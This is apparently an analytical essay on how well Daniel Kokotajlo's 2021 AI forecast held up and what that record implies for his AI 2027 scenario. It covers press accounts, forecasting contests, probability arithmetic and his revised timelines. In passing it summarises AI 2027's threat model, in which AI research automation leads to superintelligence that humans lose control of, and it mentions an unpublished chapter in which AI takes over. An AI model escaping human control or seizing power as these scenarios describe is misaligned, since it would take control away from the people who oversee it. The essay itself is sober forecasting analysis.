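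Collier's interview for Asterisk, a magazine that grew out of the effective altruism movement, was friendlier in tone and much more demanding. In her introduction, she called the predictions "frighteningly accurate", which is too strong for a post that got the chip factories, the propaganda and the divided internet wrong. But she asked Kokotajlo about each of these errors, where Labenz had asked only an open question, and she pressed him when he avoided the question. When she raised slow construction and he answered that AI had spread through society faster than he expected, she replied, "I didn't say penetration. I said physical world stuff." Hers is the fairest of these accounts because readers could see the evidence against her own overall judgment.

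By that summer some of the publicity no longer mentioned the old post. The description of *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (Bartlett, 2026), a July episode of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, introduces Kokotajlo as "one of the world's leading AI forecasters" and mentions AI 2027 and its follow-up, AI 2040. These are a worse basis for that title than the 2021 post, because most of the years the post covered had passed, while the central events of AI 2027 were still in the future. The description also gives his estimate as a 70 percent chance of human extinction, but when Roose reported the same figure in 2024, it covered catastrophic harm as well.

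### Whether one sentence was enough

Roose's April 2025 statement is the easiest of these to defend. He was reporting on a new scenario and used the old post as background. He made about the most modest claim that the record allows, and every later review of the post supports it. He also included a critic's view and his own doubts. Alexander's longer account had more detail but also more mistakes.

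But saying that Kokotajlo got "a number" of predictions right doesn't tell a reader much, because the post contains dozens and almost anyone who makes that many will get some right. Readers will still take the sentence as an endorsement, because Roose gave it as one of his reasons for taking AI 2027 seriously. The failures he left out are especially relevant to his article. Kokotajlo's worst misses were about politics and persuasion, and Roose opened with a political scenario in which Chinese spies steal American AI secrets and the White House rushes to retaliate.

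The sentence is accurate, but the omission is a real fault. Lack of space doesn't excuse it, because about twenty words would have been enough to say that Kokotajlo correctly predicted popular chatbots and chip export controls, but also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

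## What a good record on the first scenario says about AI 2027

In AI 2027, a fictional American company automates coding and then AI research during 2027. This sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Humans then lose control of it and die, or, in the second ending, slow down in time to prevent this. Readers of press accounts that mentioned the 2021 post alongside this story could easily infer that Kokotajlo was right last time, so his new scenario deserves more weight.

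AI 2027 describes faster progress than Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was about a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

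### What other forecasters expected in 2021

There is a decent argument for taking AI 2027 more seriously because of the first scenario's record. Kokotajlo looked up to five years ahead, wrote before ChatGPT, and attached dates and numbers to his claims when few others did. How impressive this is depends on what other informed people expected at the time. A researcher began paying forecasters to answer a similar question in the month the scenario was published, which allows a comparison.

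In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard tests) by each June from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best AI had scored 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent, about what they had forecast for 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was about 68. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests. Progress was also a little faster than they expected on a video test, and a little slower on recognising images altered to fool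 a model.

Part of the MATH miss was bad luck, because the record score came out on the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier the best score was around 7 percent, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its good record. Its members thought there was about a 75 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be no higher than 50.3 percent. Lifland, who had also entered the contest, later called his own MATH forecast "quite poor".

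Kokotajlo's post looks good beside these forecasts, though the comparison is loose. He made no prediction about MATH, and the reasoning models in his story were still drifting into gibberish in 2024. But he got the general direction and rough speed of progress right at a time when people with good forecasting records expected too little.

That advantage may not have lasted long. Steinhardt started making his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he found that the MATH result had landed at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's forecasters again did worst. Forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting five. Still, Steinhardt had been badly surprised only weeks before he made these forecasts,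 and paying close attention seems to have been most of what he needed to improve.

In 2025, Thane asked Kokotajlo whether his advantage was in predicting unusually well, or in watching the right field before others did and then making fairly basic extrapolations. Kokotajlo answered that watching the right field early and extrapolating is the best way to predict well. That is a reasonable defence of his method, but the advantage of being early shrinks as more people watch the same field, and by 2025 a great many people were watching AI. Thane found AI 2027 "ordinary" compared with the older post, close to what well-informed people already expected. Kokotajlo guessed that two-thirds of the difference came from Thane having learned more since 2021, and one-third from the new scenario being more cautious.

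### Nineteen correct claims, but only a few bets

Spicer marked 19 of the 35 claims fully right, but many of those 19 follow from one prediction, that language models would keep getting more useful as developers scaled them up. If that was true, popular chatbots, excited investors, expensive training runs and rising revenue all became likely, so the 19 claims shouldn't be counted as 19 separate pieces of evidence.

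The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of Kokotajlo's ability. Suppose a gifted forecaster gets each claim right 70 percent of the time and an ordinary one 50 percent. A reader initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a particular forecaster is gifted. Each correct claim, if independent of the others, multiplies the odds that the forecaster is gifted by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

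- If all 19 successes are independent, the odds rise by 1.4^19, or about 600, and the reader ends up almost 99 percent sure that the forecaster is gifted.
- If the 19 successes come from four underlying bets, the odds rise by 1.4^4, or about 3.8, and the reader ends up only 30 percent sure.

Both calculations leave out the failures. If Kokotajlo's seven failures were independent, they would multiply the odds by 0.6^7, which cuts the 600 to about 17. But the failures aren't independent either. The predictions of AI censorship and a divided internet both came largely from one assumption about technology companies, so counting them as entirely separate mistakes would be unfair.

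AI 2027 assumes continued progress, as the first scenario did. That assumption has held since 2021, which supports AI 2027, especially its early chapters. But it equally supports anyone else's forecast that assumed the same, so it isn't much of a reason to prefer Kokotajlo's version of what happens next.

There is also a selection effect. Journalists noticed the 2021 post because so much of it had come true, and a forecast chosen for that reason tends to overstate its author's skill. The effect is probably modest here, because few people had written anything comparable, and the best of a dozen forecasts is less likely to be a fluke than the best of ten thousand. But other bold forecasters did worse. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been too bullish about when AGI would arrive, as had a few other people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic. He considered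 them a clear minority compared with the people who had dismissed AGI as science fiction.

This problem mostly doesn't apply to AI 2027. AI 2027 came out when people were already watching, so its results count whether they are good or bad.

### What the 2021 post could not test

Collier told Kokotajlo that she found parts of AI 2027 implausible, especially in its second half, but that his 2021 post had been "pretty right". She asked how far the post's accuracy should move her towards believing him in general. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said.

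Kokotajlo thought AI 2027 was easier to get right because it looks fewer years ahead, but harder because it covers more technological change. He said the 2021 post had to predict the steps from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to chain of thought, then to agents. AI 2027 also has to predict very large groups of agents working together, models that keep learning while in use, completely new architectures and the intelligence explosion. A year earlier, he had similarly told Thane that the old post extended fairly ordinary trends, while the new one does that for about two years and then "things go wild". He thought it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the first post did in 2025.

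Collier replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo thinks people overuse that phrase, because they are often wrong about which claims are extraordinary. He argued that economists who say GDP can never grow by more than 10 percent a year would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution by the same reasoning. Collier answered that at almost any time in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to rule out an intelligence explosion. But Collier is right that predicting one requires more evidence than predicting better chatbots did, and the 2021 post can't provide any, because Kokotajlo never published the chapter in which AI takes over.

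The first post did worst on politics, so its record gives less support to the political predictions in AI 2027. One of these, in the section "China Wakes Up", was that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and concentrate their computing power by mid-2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this had not happened. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

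Nardo also thinks Kokotajlo's forecasts have become less precise, even though he now has a team, a mathematical model and a shorter horizon. The 2021 post told a single story, while the newer work has wide probability distributions and separate branches for different political choices. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it. This is a sensible way to isolate the technical question, but it means nobody can grade those dates on how governments respond.

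### How AI 2027 has done so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that, overall, the quantities it forecast had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. Coding was behind, with the best model scoring 74.5 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, against a forecast of 85 percent. They considered most of the qualitative predictions on pace, but the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the three to nine months they had predicted.

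The 65 percent score depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 75 percent when they averaged all 15 predictions individually, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They deserve credit for choosing the method that gave them the lower score.

The newsletter Second Thoughts made a more serious criticism. By the forecasters' own estimate, "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17 percent of what they had predicted. The 65 percent mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is relevant to how useful AI is, but it doesn't answer the point about uplift, which drives the intelligence explosion. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the low uplift figure mainly to having lowered their estimate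 of uplift at the start.

By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. This isn't quite comparable with the February figure, because the forecasters had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had come out low. They were pleased with the section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", and named public awareness of AI as their biggest numerical error. A pace somewhat below 100 percent is roughly what one should expect from a scenario its authors thought was on the fast side.

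Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was bolder than most predictions. AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote.

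Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd took the 70 to 90 percent figure from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, so his verdict isn't independent. AI also progressed faster than nearly everyone expected, so any bold forecaster would have done well. This record is still better evidence for AI 2027 than anything in the 2021 post because it concerns the scenario itself, though it covers only the chapters before the intelligence explosion.

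### The changing dates

Kokotajlo has moved his dates both earlier and later since the scenario came out. The rows in the table use different milestones, so the later dates aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

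| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

In January 2026, the Guardian and other newspapers reported the later dates. The Guardian wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story with the same text as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the new dates as the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected, among other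 things, that the Guardian and others had presented the default output of its online model, which used Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's view. The papers were still right that his timeline had lengthened, since his median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later in nine months.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the medians for AGI earlier again, by about a year and a half. The biggest change came in November, after the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in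 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

This reflects well on the scenario's accuracy but not on the forecasters' later work. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a large acceleration by November was less than 4 percent. Someone who trusted his judgment in January 2026 would have expected AGI at the end of 2030, rather than in 2027 as in the scenario.

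The new estimate is also shaky. It concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would be adding only about a quarter to the pace, and reality would probably not be ahead of the scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worried that some people were overreacting, and also thought they should have made a large part of that change months before.

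Kokotajlo defended his position against Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, in a conversation that Patel published on 27 November. Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find ways to get more research out of a fixed stock of chips, the research produces better AI systems, and the loop continues until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years and said the evidence didn't justify more. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. He may be right, but his success in predicting chatbots, training runs and assistants does little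 to show whether he is, because none of those forecasts depended on AI improving itself.
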